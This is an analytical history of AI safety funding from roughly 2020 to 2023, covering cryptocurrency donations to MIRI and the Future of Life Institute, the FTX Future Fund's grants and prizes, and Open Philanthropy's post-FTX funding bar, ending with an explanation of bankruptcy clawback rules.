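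In a reply to a reader of his 2024 overview, Tallinn attributed the location of his grantees partly to "path-dependency". He wrote that when he became interested in AI safety, nearly everyone who knew about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from a few at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and that he found his collaborators there. Groups in Berkeley and Oxford appear repeatedly in the grant lists, which is consistent with his account.

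Tallinn doesn't assume that his grants do good. When a reader of the 2021 overview asked about software projects that others might misuse, he replied that negative side effects could spoil the expected value of almost any longtermist project, because such projects aim for results several steps away from the work itself. The same worry applies to AI safety research, since a better understanding of AI systems can also help companies build more powerful ones.

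Some of his AI donations did not concern catastrophic risk. In November 2020 he gave 350 ether, then worth roughly $160,000, to Faculty AI, a London company in which he had already invested. Fortune (2020) described the gift as funding for work on present-day problems such as algorithmic bias and data privacy, so it does not belong in the totals.

### The gifts to MIRI

In 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received two large cryptocurrency donations, about $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and about $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Together they slightly exceeded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total grants for all causes that year. They were about two and a half times as large as Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI, its largest to the institute up to then.

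The anonymous donor let MIRI spend up to $2.5 million a year until 2024, with the rest available in 2025. The gift therefore adds $15.6 million to the 2021 total if counted by award year, but only $5 million to 2021 and 2022 combined if counted by when MIRI could spend it.

SFF granted MIRI $883,000 in 2020 but made no general grant to it in 2021 or 2022, perhaps because the cryptocurrency donations had already covered MIRI's needs. If so, part of the donations replaced other funding, and SFF could instead give other groups the money it would have granted MIRI.

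The anonymous donor's reasons for giving are not publicly known. High cryptocurrency prices may have been a factor, since they were near a peak in the spring of 2021 and a donor with a large gain had more to give. American donors can also avoid capital gains tax by donating an asset that has risen in value, which makes a price peak a good time to give.

### The $665 million gift

Buterin's other gift in 2021 was far larger. He gave the Future of Life Institute tokens of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him about half of the total supply unasked. The institute booked the gift at $665 million, about nine times what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year and about a thousand times the $640,000 the institute had received in SFF's first four rounds.

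The recorded $665 million is the number of tokens multiplied by their price around the time of the gift, not the cash the institute raised. Selling so many tokens can push the price down sharply, though it can recover if the seller waits. Grant lists don't record the proceeds from the institute's sales, which could have been higher or lower than $665 million.

Uncertainty about the proceeds would not justify leaving the gift out. Even if the institute had realised only a tenth of the booked value, it would have had $66 million, almost as much as Open Philanthropy's $73 million for AI in 2021. A better reason to exclude Buterin's gift is that it was not for AI alone, since the institute also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Most of the money also stayed unspent for years, so the size of the gift is a poor measure of the funding AI safety researchers had in 2021 or 2022. Including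 it would make the yearly totals rise and then fall sharply, although researchers experienced no such fall in funding.

A better method is to count the institute's own grants in the years it makes them. In 2021 it announced a $25 million programme of AI safety grants and fellowships with Buterin's money. The public tally that leaves out the $665 million lists the same amount for the institute, which suggests that it counted this programme. If so, the tally already includes the part of Buterin's gift that had a clear AI purpose, and adding the full $665 million would count that $25 million twice.

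## February to October 2022: the FTX Future Fund

Like Tallinn's giving, the FTX Future Fund depended on cryptocurrency, but it relied on the success of a single exchange. It opened at the end of February 2022 and within four months had awarded about $20 million to AI projects, or about $5 million a month. Open Philanthropy's AI grants averaged about $6 million a month that year.

### Up to a billion dollars in a year

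FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) set out a plan to distribute at least $100 million that year. The fund could in principle manage $1 billion, more than twice what Open Philanthropy had recommended for all causes in 2021. It wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI and the prevention of catastrophic pandemics.

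The fund was part of the FTX Foundation (Blockworks, *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*). It never disclosed an endowment, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). Nobody outside FTX could therefore check whether the billion dollars existed.

Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan ran the Future Fund, according to its entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Beckstead had come from Open Philanthropy, where he helped write the account of AI risk for its deep learning call for proposals. The Future Fund had even fewer people than Open Philanthropy relative to the sums it was discussing, so it spent 2022 testing ways to give money away that took little staff time.

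### Three routes to a grant

By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, as Beckstead and colleagues (2022) report in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. They came through a public call for applications, through regranting, and from the staff directly:

| | Open call | Regranting | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 69 | 168 | 25 |
| Total | $26 million | $31 million | $73 million |
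| Average size | $380,000 | $185,000 | $2.9 million |
| Usual time to a decision | about two weeks | up to 72 hours | not published |
| AI grants | 15 | 60 | 1 |
| AI money | $5 million | $11 million | $5 million |
| AI share of the route's money | 19% | 35% | 7% |

The open call gave people three weeks to apply and drew more than 1,700 applications. The first reviewers scored each one out of ten. A fifth scored six or more, and the fund accepted 18% of those, or about 61 of the 69 winners. The team could reject most applications quickly but spent a lot of time arguing over borderline ones, and the process took about twice as long as they had hoped.

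The call also failed to attract the people the team most wanted, technology founders from outside effective altruism who might start something new. Most of the interesting applications came from people already in the movement or already working on these subjects. One reader of the update doubted that this was strong evidence, since three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job to come up with a fundable project. Another reader, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, had not heard of the fund until mid-April. The team decided not to run another call in the next couple of months.

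Regranting suited the fund better. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes a first group of 21 people, most with budgets between $250,000 and a few million dollars to use within six months. In April the fund expanded the group to more than 100 and set aside over $100 million for the trial. A regrantor found a project, dealt with the grantee and submitted a recommendation. Staff then checked it for possible harm and conflicts of interest, but mostly did not second-guess whether it was the best use of the money. They were less willing to approve grants to organisations that other effective altruist funders already supported, because they wanted to find new opportunities.

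The fund paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants, with extra if it later backed a project they had started. Even so, by mid-June more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, and together they had used less than a third of their money. The team still liked regranting best because it took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and the team thought it would otherwise have missed most of the projects that regrantors funded.

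The fund kept the regrantors' names secret. Readers who defended this said that applicants would swamp anyone on a public list and tailor projects to that person's tastes. One of them conceded that secrecy makes favouritism harder to spot, but pointed out that the open call had offset this by letting strangers apply. With no new call planned, a researcher who didn't know a regrantor had no obvious way to seek funding.

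The staff's own 25 grants made up 55% of the money. The largest were $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors; about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism; and a $10 million investment in HelixNano, which was developing a Covid-19 vaccine. The team expected that other funders would have paid for most of the best of these projects anyway, in which case FTX's money for those projects replaced other funding instead of adding to it.

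### Where the AI money went

The fund considered AI one of its top priorities, but AI received only 15% of the money. Pandemic preparedness received $30 million, and effective altruism received more. Regrantors, who picked projects one at a time, were the most inclined to choose AI and made 60 of the 76 AI grants.

About half of the $20 million went to two grants. One, recommended by a regrantor, gave $5 million to Ought. The other was a staff-led grant of about $5 million to a recipient that Beckstead and colleagues do not name. The remaining 74 grants averaged about $140,000, and many were much smaller. More than 20 university students, most of them interested in AI safety, each received between $3,000 and $20,000 for a summer of study or research.

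These are the ten largest grants mainly about AI on a late-July copy of the fund's public list, along with one that also covered immigration policy:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5,000,000 | Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell | $1,500,000 | Mathematical theory of alignment |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1,000,000 | Three years of work on AI policy and skilled immigration |
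| Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $800,000 | Helping AI learn human values that carry over to new situations |
| Sergey Levine, Berkeley | $600,000 | Whether language models trained by reinforcement learning might deceive people |
| ML Safety Scholars | $490,000 | A nine-week summer course for up to 100 students |
| Gabriel Recchia, Cambridge | $380,000 | Training language models to find flaws in other models' arguments |
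| Olle Häggström, Chalmers | $380,000 | Research and policy work on existential risk, including AI |
| Brian Christian | $300,000 | A book on human values and alignment |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Salaries and costs of a training programme |
| Daniel Brown, Utah | $280,000 | Ways to check whether a system's values match people's |

Ought wanted people to supervise each step of a model's reasoning instead of scoring only its final answer. This might let them keep control of a model doing work too difficult for them to judge by its results. Losing control of such a model was one of the two dangers described in Open Philanthropy's deep learning call, and Recchia's project also addressed it. He planned to train versions of GPT-3 to criticise other models' arguments, then test whether the criticism helped people without expert knowledge reach the right verdict.

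Another $250,000 paid for a contest to find "inverse scaling", tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The contest addressed whether some abilities get worse as the average error falls, which the scaling laws leave open. As with Open Philanthropy's call, the language-model results clearly influenced which projects received money, even if they didn't affect how much money was available.

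Levine's grant was the largest AI award from the open call, and the team singled it out as one it would probably not have considered otherwise. According to ABI's summary, the fund gave grants above $100,000 to at least 20 researchers at leading universities, and more than $13 million to university projects across all subjects.

Two of the best-known recipients are missing from the table. Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse* says that FTX paid $6.5 million between May and September 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and trains newcomers. It also lists $1.25 million for Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which later returned the money. The site's fact check marks both claims as unsupported by the article cited, so these amounts are less certain than those on the fund's list. The dates suggest that the unnamed $5 million grant may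 have been part of the Center for AI Safety's money, but Beckstead and colleagues give no purpose for it. The centre also ran ML Safety Scholars, so adding that programme's $490,000 to the $6.5 million could count some of the money twice.

### From $20 million to $32 million

McAleese gives the same $20 million for February to June. His total from the fund's grant database is about $32 million, which implies another $12 million by August. That is surprisingly large, because Fortune (2022) reports that the fund had awarded $160 million across all causes by 1 September, only $28 million more than in June. The team had said in June that it would probably make another $25 million of grants soon. If all of the extra $12 million was new, more than 40% of the summer's money went to AI, up from 15% in the spring.

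A large grant to the Center for AI Safety could explain part of the jump. McAleese's script may also have included grants that the fund had filed under other headings. Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, received $2 million, which the fund's update describes as support for LessWrong, events and office space for effective altruist organisations. The wide count of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving includes LessWrong, so a comparable count here would include this $2 million. The Future Fund's AI giving was therefore between $20 million and a little over $32 million, and the lower figure is a firm count only up to June.

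The EA Forum's entry gives a total of only about $100 million for all causes. The late-July list adds up to at least $90 million, so the entry probably counts only the grants the fund had published. All of these totals are for grants awarded, some of which the fund never paid in full.

### The Anthropic shares

FTX's largest payment for AI was an investment in Anthropic, made outside the Future Fund. In April 2022 Bankman-Fried led a $580 million funding round for the AI company, which Dario and Daniela Amodei had founded with other former OpenAI staff. He and his companies contributed about $500 million. In total, FTX paid or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI organisations, including Anthropic. Excluding Anthropic, the total was roughly $30 million, close to McAleese's figure.

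Bankman-Fried's companies received shares in return for the $500 million, so it was an investment rather than philanthropy. Their stake was just under 8% of Anthropic by the time of the bankruptcy. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company employs many safety researchers, but it did not promise to spend any fixed portion of the money on safety.

In 2024 the FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares in two parts, for about $884 million and then about $450 million. The shares had cost $500 million, and the proceeds of more than $1.3 billion went towards repaying FTX's creditors. Anthropic kept the original $500 million and had new shareholders. A Future Fund grant to a non-profit gave the estate no shares to sell, so the estate could only ask for the cash back.

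Counting the Anthropic investment would multiply FTX's AI total by about 17 and make it seven times Open Philanthropy's for 2022. It would also require counting the investment by Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million first round in 2021.

The Future Fund's $132 million total includes its own investments as well as grants. The investments on the public list come to at least $19 million, mostly in vaccine and medical companies. None was for AI safety, so the $20 million for AI does not include any investments.

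### Prizes for changing the fund's mind

On 23 September 2022 the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its views about AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) explained that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgements that they thought outsiders had not examined closely enough. They suspected that at least one of three things was true: AI risk was "a misguided sideshow", the fund needed to concentrate on AI even more, or it was right about AI in general but working on the wrong parts of the problem. Finding out, they wrote, "would change how we allocate hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)".

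They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) by its economic effects. It would exist when computer programs could do any job a person can do for $25 an hour or less, or when AI had changed the world as profoundly as that would. The fund published a probability for each of three propositions, and the shift that would earn a prize:

| Proposition | Published view | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
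|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

These probabilities were Beckstead's own and not necessarily the rest of the team's. They were odds at which he would be willing to bet either way.

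Converting the probabilities to odds shows roughly how strong an argument had to be. To move the probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 45%, an entrant needed evidence about 3.3 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Lowering it from 20% to 10% required evidence only 2.25 times as likely if AGI isn't coming by then as if it is, so it was somewhat easier to win by arguing that AGI was further off. Raising it from 20% to 75% required evidence 12 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't.

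A month earlier, Cotra had raised her own forecast for 2036 by about that first amount, to 35%. Beckstead mentioned that her timelines had become shorter, but he kept his own forecast at 20% by 2043. He described it as giving the years just ahead about twice the weight of those at the end of the century. If the yearly probability declines steadily at that rate and totals 60% by 2100, his forecast implies about 13% by 2036 and 34% by 2060. Karnofsky had given about 50% by 2060, so by this measure Beckstead, the fund's leader, expected AGI later than either of his former colleagues did.

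Beckstead was closer to Carlsmith on the danger itself. The same line gives about a 41% chance of AGI by 2070, and multiplying that by 15% gives an overall risk of about 6%. That is just above Carlsmith's original 5%, which Beckstead thought was perhaps somewhat low.

The smaller prizes rewarded work that did not move a probability enough to win a large prize. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and the same for a standard critique of its position. It also guaranteed at least $50,000 each for the three most informative entries and $15,000 each for at least three more, a total of at least $195,000. Because entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake, a panel of superforecasters would separately review some entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused a large prize, the entrant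 would receive at least $200,000.

No other funder in this period tied its budget to forecasts so openly. But Beckstead and colleagues never published a schedule showing how much the fund would spend at probabilities such as 7% or 35%. The prizes were also poorly suited to their third worry, because someone could show that the fund was paying for the wrong kind of safety research without changing any of the three probabilities.

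Beckstead's reasons for his views help explain why the money went to AI at all. He had long believed that computers would eventually do whatever brains can do, and that it was natural to give AGI a real chance of arriving within 20 years. For the details he relied on Open Philanthropy's reports by Carlsmith, Davidson and Cotra, partly because he knew them well. Progress in deep learning impressed him enough that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but it did not change his other estimates much. Beckstead, who ran the fund, was thus saying fairly directly that recent AI results mattered less than older convictions. Bankman-Fried's wealth and his choice of people who already cared about AI explain the Future Fund's arrival better than those results do.

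The competition was due to close on 23 December, by which time FTX was bankrupt and the team had resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes, and encouraged entrants to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning.

Open Philanthropy (2023) opened that contest in March 2023, calling it the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's. It asked entrants for the probability of AGI by January 2043 and the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. Entries could be first published any time since 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund announced its prizes, so entrants could submit work they had started for the earlier competition. Open Philanthropy offered six prizes totalling $225,000, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's largest single prize.

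## November 2022 to January 2023: the FTX bankruptcy and Open Philanthropy's pause

The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022, according to Fortune (2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. ABI puts both events on 11 November. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that paid for the fund. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

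Open Philanthropy paused most of its new longtermist grants that same week, including those for AI safety. It resumed about seven weeks later with a higher funding bar, so a project had to look like better value than before to get a grant. The FTX collapse was only part of the reason, as the fortune behind Open Philanthropy had also shrunk during 2022.

### What the fund had promised

Most accounts give a figure of $160 million for the Future Fund, but they disagree about what it measures. Fortune called it the amount awarded. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (Sempere, 2022) described it as money that the FTX Foundation had "given out", and others have treated it as the amount the fund left unpaid.

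The $160 million figure comes from the fund itself. *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), published by the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, relayed the fund's full statement a month before the collapse. It reports that the fund's staff had committed over $160 million in grants and investments by 1 September, and that regrantors had committed over $50 million more. The $160 million therefore counts commitments, some of which the fund had already paid, and leaves out those made by regrantors, about a quarter of the total.

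The fund's June total included regranting and the $160 million did not, so the like-for-like increase over the summer was about $78 million, not the $28 million difference between the two totals. McAleese's count implies about $12 million of new AI grants in roughly the same period, or 15% of the increase, which was also AI's share in the spring.

The fund published its commitments but not its payments, so how much of the $210 million it paid is much less certain. According to a press report, $90 million had gone through the fund. One reader on the EA Forum took this as the amount paid and guessed that the fund had paid about $100 million in total. If so, about $110 million went unpaid. But the grants on the fund's public list in late July also added up to about $90 million, so the press figure may have been for grants awarded, not paid.

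Some of FTX's promises were especially at risk because the money was due in instalments. The news organisation ProPublica, for instance, was still expecting payments in April 2023 and April 2024 from Building a Stronger Future, another of Bankman-Fried's foundations. Fortune reported that the foundation had put both on hold.

If AI's share of all commitments was 15%, the fund had promised AI projects about $32 million by September, the same as McAleese's total. If it paid AI grants at the same rate as its other grants, about $17 million of that was never paid. The unpaid amount could be lower, since many AI grants were small awards to individuals that the fund could pay all at once.

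AI safety lost more money in future grants than in promised grants that went unpaid. From March to August 2022, the Future Fund promised AI projects about $5 million a month, a pace of about $64 million a year. Open Philanthropy's AI grants totaled $74 million in 2022. Nobody knows how long the Future Fund would have kept up that pace, but its collapse removed a funder that was briefly almost as large as Open Philanthropy in this field.

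### Why Open Philanthropy paused

The pause covered new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Staff could still approve urgent grants that seemed clearly worth making, especially small ones, and Open Philanthropy kept its existing promises. Karnofsky's *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023), posted on 30 January, says the pause had ended about a month earlier.

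The pause probably delayed only a small amount of AI funding. At Open Philanthropy's average pace for 2022, stopping all AI grants for seven weeks would have delayed about $10 million, and the pause was not complete. The Center for AI Safety's $5.16 million grant is dated November, though Open Philanthropy may have approved it before the pause.

Karnofsky had given three reasons for raising the bar. The first was that although Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, projects that had relied on the Future Fund would now come to Open Philanthropy, so "we'll have to fund a lower percentage of them". The second was "general market movements (particularly the fall in META stock)", which mattered because Moskovitz had made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta. The third was that the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's spending on it were both growing, and he expected that growth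 to continue.

The loss of FTX's money left more good projects competing for Open Philanthropy's funding, while the fall in share prices reduced how much Open Philanthropy could expect to spend.

Berger writes that the stock market decline led Open Philanthropy to change its plans midway through 2022 and adjust the bar for its global health grants. Its longtermist grantmaking continued until FTX collapsed in November. Falling share prices would probably have raised the longtermist bar eventually, since Open Philanthropy had already decided that autumn to reconsider how it divided money between causes, but FTX's collapse explains why it paused longtermist grantmaking to do so that week.

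### How far the assets fell

Open Philanthropy's available assets "lost almost half their value" during 2022, according to Berger. Bloomberg's estimates of Moskovitz's wealth, as recorded in the code behind Sempere's chart, suggest a smaller fall of about a quarter, from $19 billion for 2021 to $14 billion for 2022.

Karnofsky warned that public estimates substantially understated what Open Philanthropy could draw on, partly because they left out money already in foundations. But according to Sempere, Moskovitz replied that Bloomberg's estimate looked "pretty close" apart from about $3 billion in foundations, while Forbes's was only about half of Bloomberg's. Adding the $3 billion to Bloomberg's estimate gives about $17 billion in late 2022.

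*Questioning the new “EA is funding constrained” narrative*, a post on the EA Forum, cites 80,000 Hours' 2022 figures of $22.5 billion for Open Philanthropy and $16.5 billion for FTX's founders. If Open Philanthropy had $22.5 billion before the fall and lost almost half, it had about $12 billion left. Berger had access to the accounts, so his description of the fall deserves more weight than a chart of one man's estimated wealth. But the $22.5 billion figure is second-hand, and 80,000 Hours may have compiled it after part of the fall.

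Meta's shares account for only part of the drop. Karnofsky said they made up less of the donors' portfolio than some people assumed, so other investments probably lost value too.

Good Ventures' tax filings are a poor guide to these losses because they cover only the money already in the foundation. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows its total assets rising from $4.0 billion in June 2022 to $5.9 billion in June 2023, after it received $1.9 billion in contributions. The foundation's charitable payments for all causes were $344 million in the year to June 2022 and $338 million in the following year, which included the pause. Total payments therefore barely fell, even though Open Philanthropy had become more selective about new longtermist projects.

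### Ranking eighteen months of grants

To set the new bar, Open Philanthropy's staff first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made over the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funds. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They relied on rough estimates of impact and on the judgement of the people who had chosen the grants. Each team's leader ranked that team's grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leaders.

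Staff sometimes split a grant into parts, since the first million dollars might do far more good than the second. They then divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and added up what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. They compared those costs with a sustainable annual budget and decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 in some cases, for instance if a grant took little time to investigate.

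The table shows this rule applied to Open Philanthropy's own past grants. The dollar amounts are based on a reader's count of 142 longtermist grants since July 2021, worth about $235 million, or $157 million a year.

| Place in the ranking | Share of past money | Amount a year | Under the new bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 or better | about 40% | $63 million | Fund |
| Tier 5 | about 30% | $47 million | Fund in some cases |
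| Below tier 5 | about 30% | $47 million | Do not fund |

Karnofsky's best guess was that about 55% of the money would have met the new bar. The share of grants by number could be very different, because the ten largest accounted for more than half of the $235 million. He did not consider the grants below the bar bad, but there were now more good projects than the budget could cover.

He expected total longtermist funding to stay level or rise, so money no longer spent on lower-ranked projects could go to better ones. On his 55% estimate, that would free about $71 million a year for new applicants, including the Future Fund's former grantees. The Future Fund had committed $210 million in about six months, so without a larger budget Open Philanthropy could have replaced at most about a sixth of that pace. Sempere also doubted that its staff had time to assess an extra $100 million of grants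 a year.

The ranking combined AI with biosecurity and community-building, and Open Philanthropy did not publish the share of AI grants that passed. The pass rate for AI safety grants may therefore have been higher or lower than the 55% average.

### From assets to an annual budget

The sustainable budget came from a calculation about how long the money should last. Open Philanthropy assumed that longtermist work would eventually receive 30% to 50% of its assets, and worked out how much it could spend each year if that money ran out in 20 to 50 years. In the meantime, whatever it had not yet spent would earn a return. If the return is 5% a year after inflation, the formula is:

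share of the starting capital to spend each year = 0.05 / (1 − 1.05^(−number of years))

This gives 8.0% for 20 years and 5.5% for 50 years. The rates are fairly close because a fund that lasts 50 years earns returns for much longer. A fund that spends slightly less than 5% never runs out.

With $12 billion in total assets and a 30% longtermist share, Open Philanthropy would have $3.6 billion for longtermist work. Spending 8% of that gives $288 million a year, and spending 5.5% gives $198 million. Here is the same calculation for each asset figure:

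| Total assets | Longtermist share | Longtermist capital | Annual budget over 20 years | Annual budget over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22.5 billion, before the fall | 30% | $6.75 billion | $540 million | $371 million |
| $22.5 billion, before the fall | 50% | $11.25 billion | $900 million | $619 million |
| $17 billion | 30% | $5.1 billion | $408 million | $281 million |
| $17 billion | 50% | $8.5 billion | $680 million | $468 million |
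| $12 billion | 30% | $3.6 billion | $288 million | $198 million |
| $12 billion | 50% | $6.0 billion | $480 million | $330 million |

All of these budgets are larger than the $157 million a year that Open Philanthropy had been spending. On these figures, the fall in its assets left less room for growth but did not force it to spend less. With a 30% share, annual spending could have more than tripled before reaching the 20-year limit if assets were $22.5 billion, but could not quite double if they were $12 billion.

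Karnofsky wrote that spending could "roughly double" before it reached the 20-year pace. This statement best fits the $12 billion estimate with a 30% share, though it would also fit a larger fortune if he planned to spend well above $157 million a year.

The calculation also helps separate the two shocks. A smaller fortune made it risky to fund every good project, because spending was already growing and might soon reach the limit. FTX's collapse brought in many new applicants at once. Open Philanthropy could have handled either shock more easily alone, and its figures do not show how much each one raised its funding bar.

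### Objections to the new bar

Open Philanthropy knew this was a shortcut. Karnofsky wrote that it would ideally estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant, then refuse anything worse than the worst grant it would ever otherwise make. He had seen several attempts at such estimates but trusted none of them enough to change his decisions. For the same reason, he had no answer when a reader asked whether the typical new grant now had to do two or three times as much good as before.

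Readers mainly objected to the timescale. One argued that it made little sense to plan for 50 years of AI safety research if AI might transform the world within 20. That reader thought Open Philanthropy should spend its AI money sooner, or invest it in something that would still be useful afterwards. A 10-year plan would have let Open Philanthropy spend about 13% of the capital each year, over 60% more than the 20-year plan allowed.

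Open Philanthropy replied that it might want plenty of money in a "crunch time" just before transformative AI, when people would know much more about what needed doing. Even a 10% to 25% chance that AI would take longer gave some reason to hold money back. Faster spending could still be right if there were enough good projects, but after looking over the ranking, staff did not think there were.

The disagreement depends on whether money is more useful now or just before transformative AI. Early grants can train researchers who take years to become useful, while later grants can draw on better information. In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, 18 years away. Open Philanthropy nevertheless chose a range that began at 20 years, so her earlier date did not lead it to plan on spending faster.

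Others argued that Open Philanthropy should lower its bar for a year or so instead of raising it. They reasoned that the people, ideas and assessments behind the Future Fund's grants still existed, so with less money available, each extra dollar ought to achieve more. This argument is strongest if new donors will soon arrive, because a funder that expects more money later should spend more now. Another reader answered that the Future Fund's approval did not prove that a project was good, and that closing the weakest projects might be the best use of limited money.

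Some readers wanted Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers, because founders could not tell whether their plans would meet the bar and other donors could not easily find good projects just below it. Opponents replied that people would treat one grant's tier as a verdict on the whole organisation, and that staff had ranked the grants too quickly for the exact tier to mean much. Several grantees, including people at Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, offered to let Open Philanthropy publish their tiers.

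### Emergency grants

Open Philanthropy set up a separate application route for people affected by FTX's collapse. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited applications from people still waiting for some or all of their FTX funding, people who had received it but wanted to return it, and people the collapse had harmed in some other way. Organisations that did not want to pay staff with money the bankruptcy estate might reclaim could also apply.

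Open Philanthropy did not promise to replace FTX's grants. Staff planned to judge the applications by the same standard as any others, and expected to reject some, possibly a sizeable fraction. They would give some weight to continuity, because a sudden stop can do more damage than a planned one. Applicants whose work was urgent and clearly above the new bar would hear back first, while others might wait six weeks or more. By comparison, the Future Fund's regrantors had usually been able to get a decision within 72 hours.

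Public records show only part of what this programme paid. Open Philanthropy lists $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers, a figure it updated in March 2024. The total covers biosecurity and community-building as well as AI, and excludes emergency grants to organisations, which are listed on other pages.

Smaller funders moved faster. On 13 November, two days after the bankruptcy filing, Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organisation, offered bridge grants of under $10,000 to the fund's grantees. The application form took less than ten minutes to complete, and the money came from Nonlinear's staff and other individual donors. Nonlinear later closed applications and referred applicants to Open Philanthropy or SFF.

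SFF could help on a larger scale through its speculation grants, a faster form of funding it had introduced earlier in 2022. Volunteers with their own budgets could approve these grants at any time of year, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. Tallinn doubled the budgets in response to the collapse, though at least some of the increase was probably an advance on SFF's next round rather than extra money. SFF paid only charities and projects hosted by a charity, so most independent researchers could not receive its grants directly.

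The Future Fund's collapse left a serious gap in AI safety funding. Regrantors had made most of the fund's AI grants, many of them to students and individual researchers. Those people could still apply to the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, but they had lost their fastest source of small grants.

### Effects on AI safety projects

FTX's collapse also affected money that grantees had already received. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set aside the full amount until it could return it. ARC found the decision fairly easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were willing to fill the gap.

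Open Philanthropy may have been one of those supporters. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* records a grant from it of exactly $1.25 million over two years in November 2022. No public statement connects this grant to the FTX grant, and the matching amounts could be a coincidence. If Open Philanthropy did replace the FTX money, ARC lost nothing, but other applicants had $1.25 million less to compete for. Counts of unpaid commitments don't include this kind of loss, because FTX had paid ARC in full.

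The collapse changed plans more than budgets at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Its General Longtermism team had about five full-time staff and spent roughly $721,000 between January and November 2022, partly on finding projects that could use hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Linch Zhang, who led the team, wrote in the organisation's review of its work that donors' appetite for such "megaprojects" had "gone down immensely". He attributed this mainly to FTX and partly to the fall in technology shares.

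The team had planned 20 studies of possible projects, each taking about ten hours, and had finished 13 when FTX collapsed. A model for ranking more than 100 project ideas was nearly ready, but it became much less useful once few donors could pay for the largest projects. Earlier in the year, the team had studied how people enter AI safety work and found two recruitment schemes worth testing, but nobody was running a trial of either at the end of 2022.

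The team did not have to close, because it had enough money from other donors to last until the end of 2023. Zhang also noted that it had been moving towards smaller projects before the collapse, because it was much easier to identify small projects that seemed good value. Organisations that depended on Open Philanthropy faced a slower change. Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy to end more grants than usual, but said it generally tried to give grantees time to plan.

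## 2023 to 2026: recovered grants, replacement money and later totals

Groups that had already received FTX money could not be sure of keeping it, because the administrators of a bankrupt company's estate can sue to recover some of its earlier payments (a clawback) and repay creditors. AI safety groups lost fairly little to clawbacks, but much more in grants that the Future Fund would have made later. Yearly giving did not clearly pass its 2022 level until 2025.

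### How a clawback works

American law gives an estate two main ways to recover a grant.

A **preference claim** covers payments that an insolvent company made to its creditors in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. The rule stops a failing company from paying some creditors in full while others get little, and the estate does not have to show dishonesty. A gift does not usually repay a debt, so a grantee could argue that the rule did not apply, unless FTX had made a legally binding promise to pay.

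A **fraudulent-transfer claim** under federal law covers transfers made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing, and an estate can also use state laws, many of which allow four years. The estate can win by proving either that the company meant to cheat its creditors or that it was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for its money. The recipient may be innocent in either case. Charities are vulnerable to these claims because a donor usually gets nothing of comparable value back.

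For FTX, which filed on 11 November 2022, the dates were:

| Rule | Period or deadline |
|---|---|
| Preference claims | Payments from 13 August 2022 |
| Federal fraudulent-transfer claims | Payments from November 2020 |
| State fraudulent-transfer claims, where the limit is four years | Payments from November 2018 |
| Last day for the estate to sue | 11 November 2024 |

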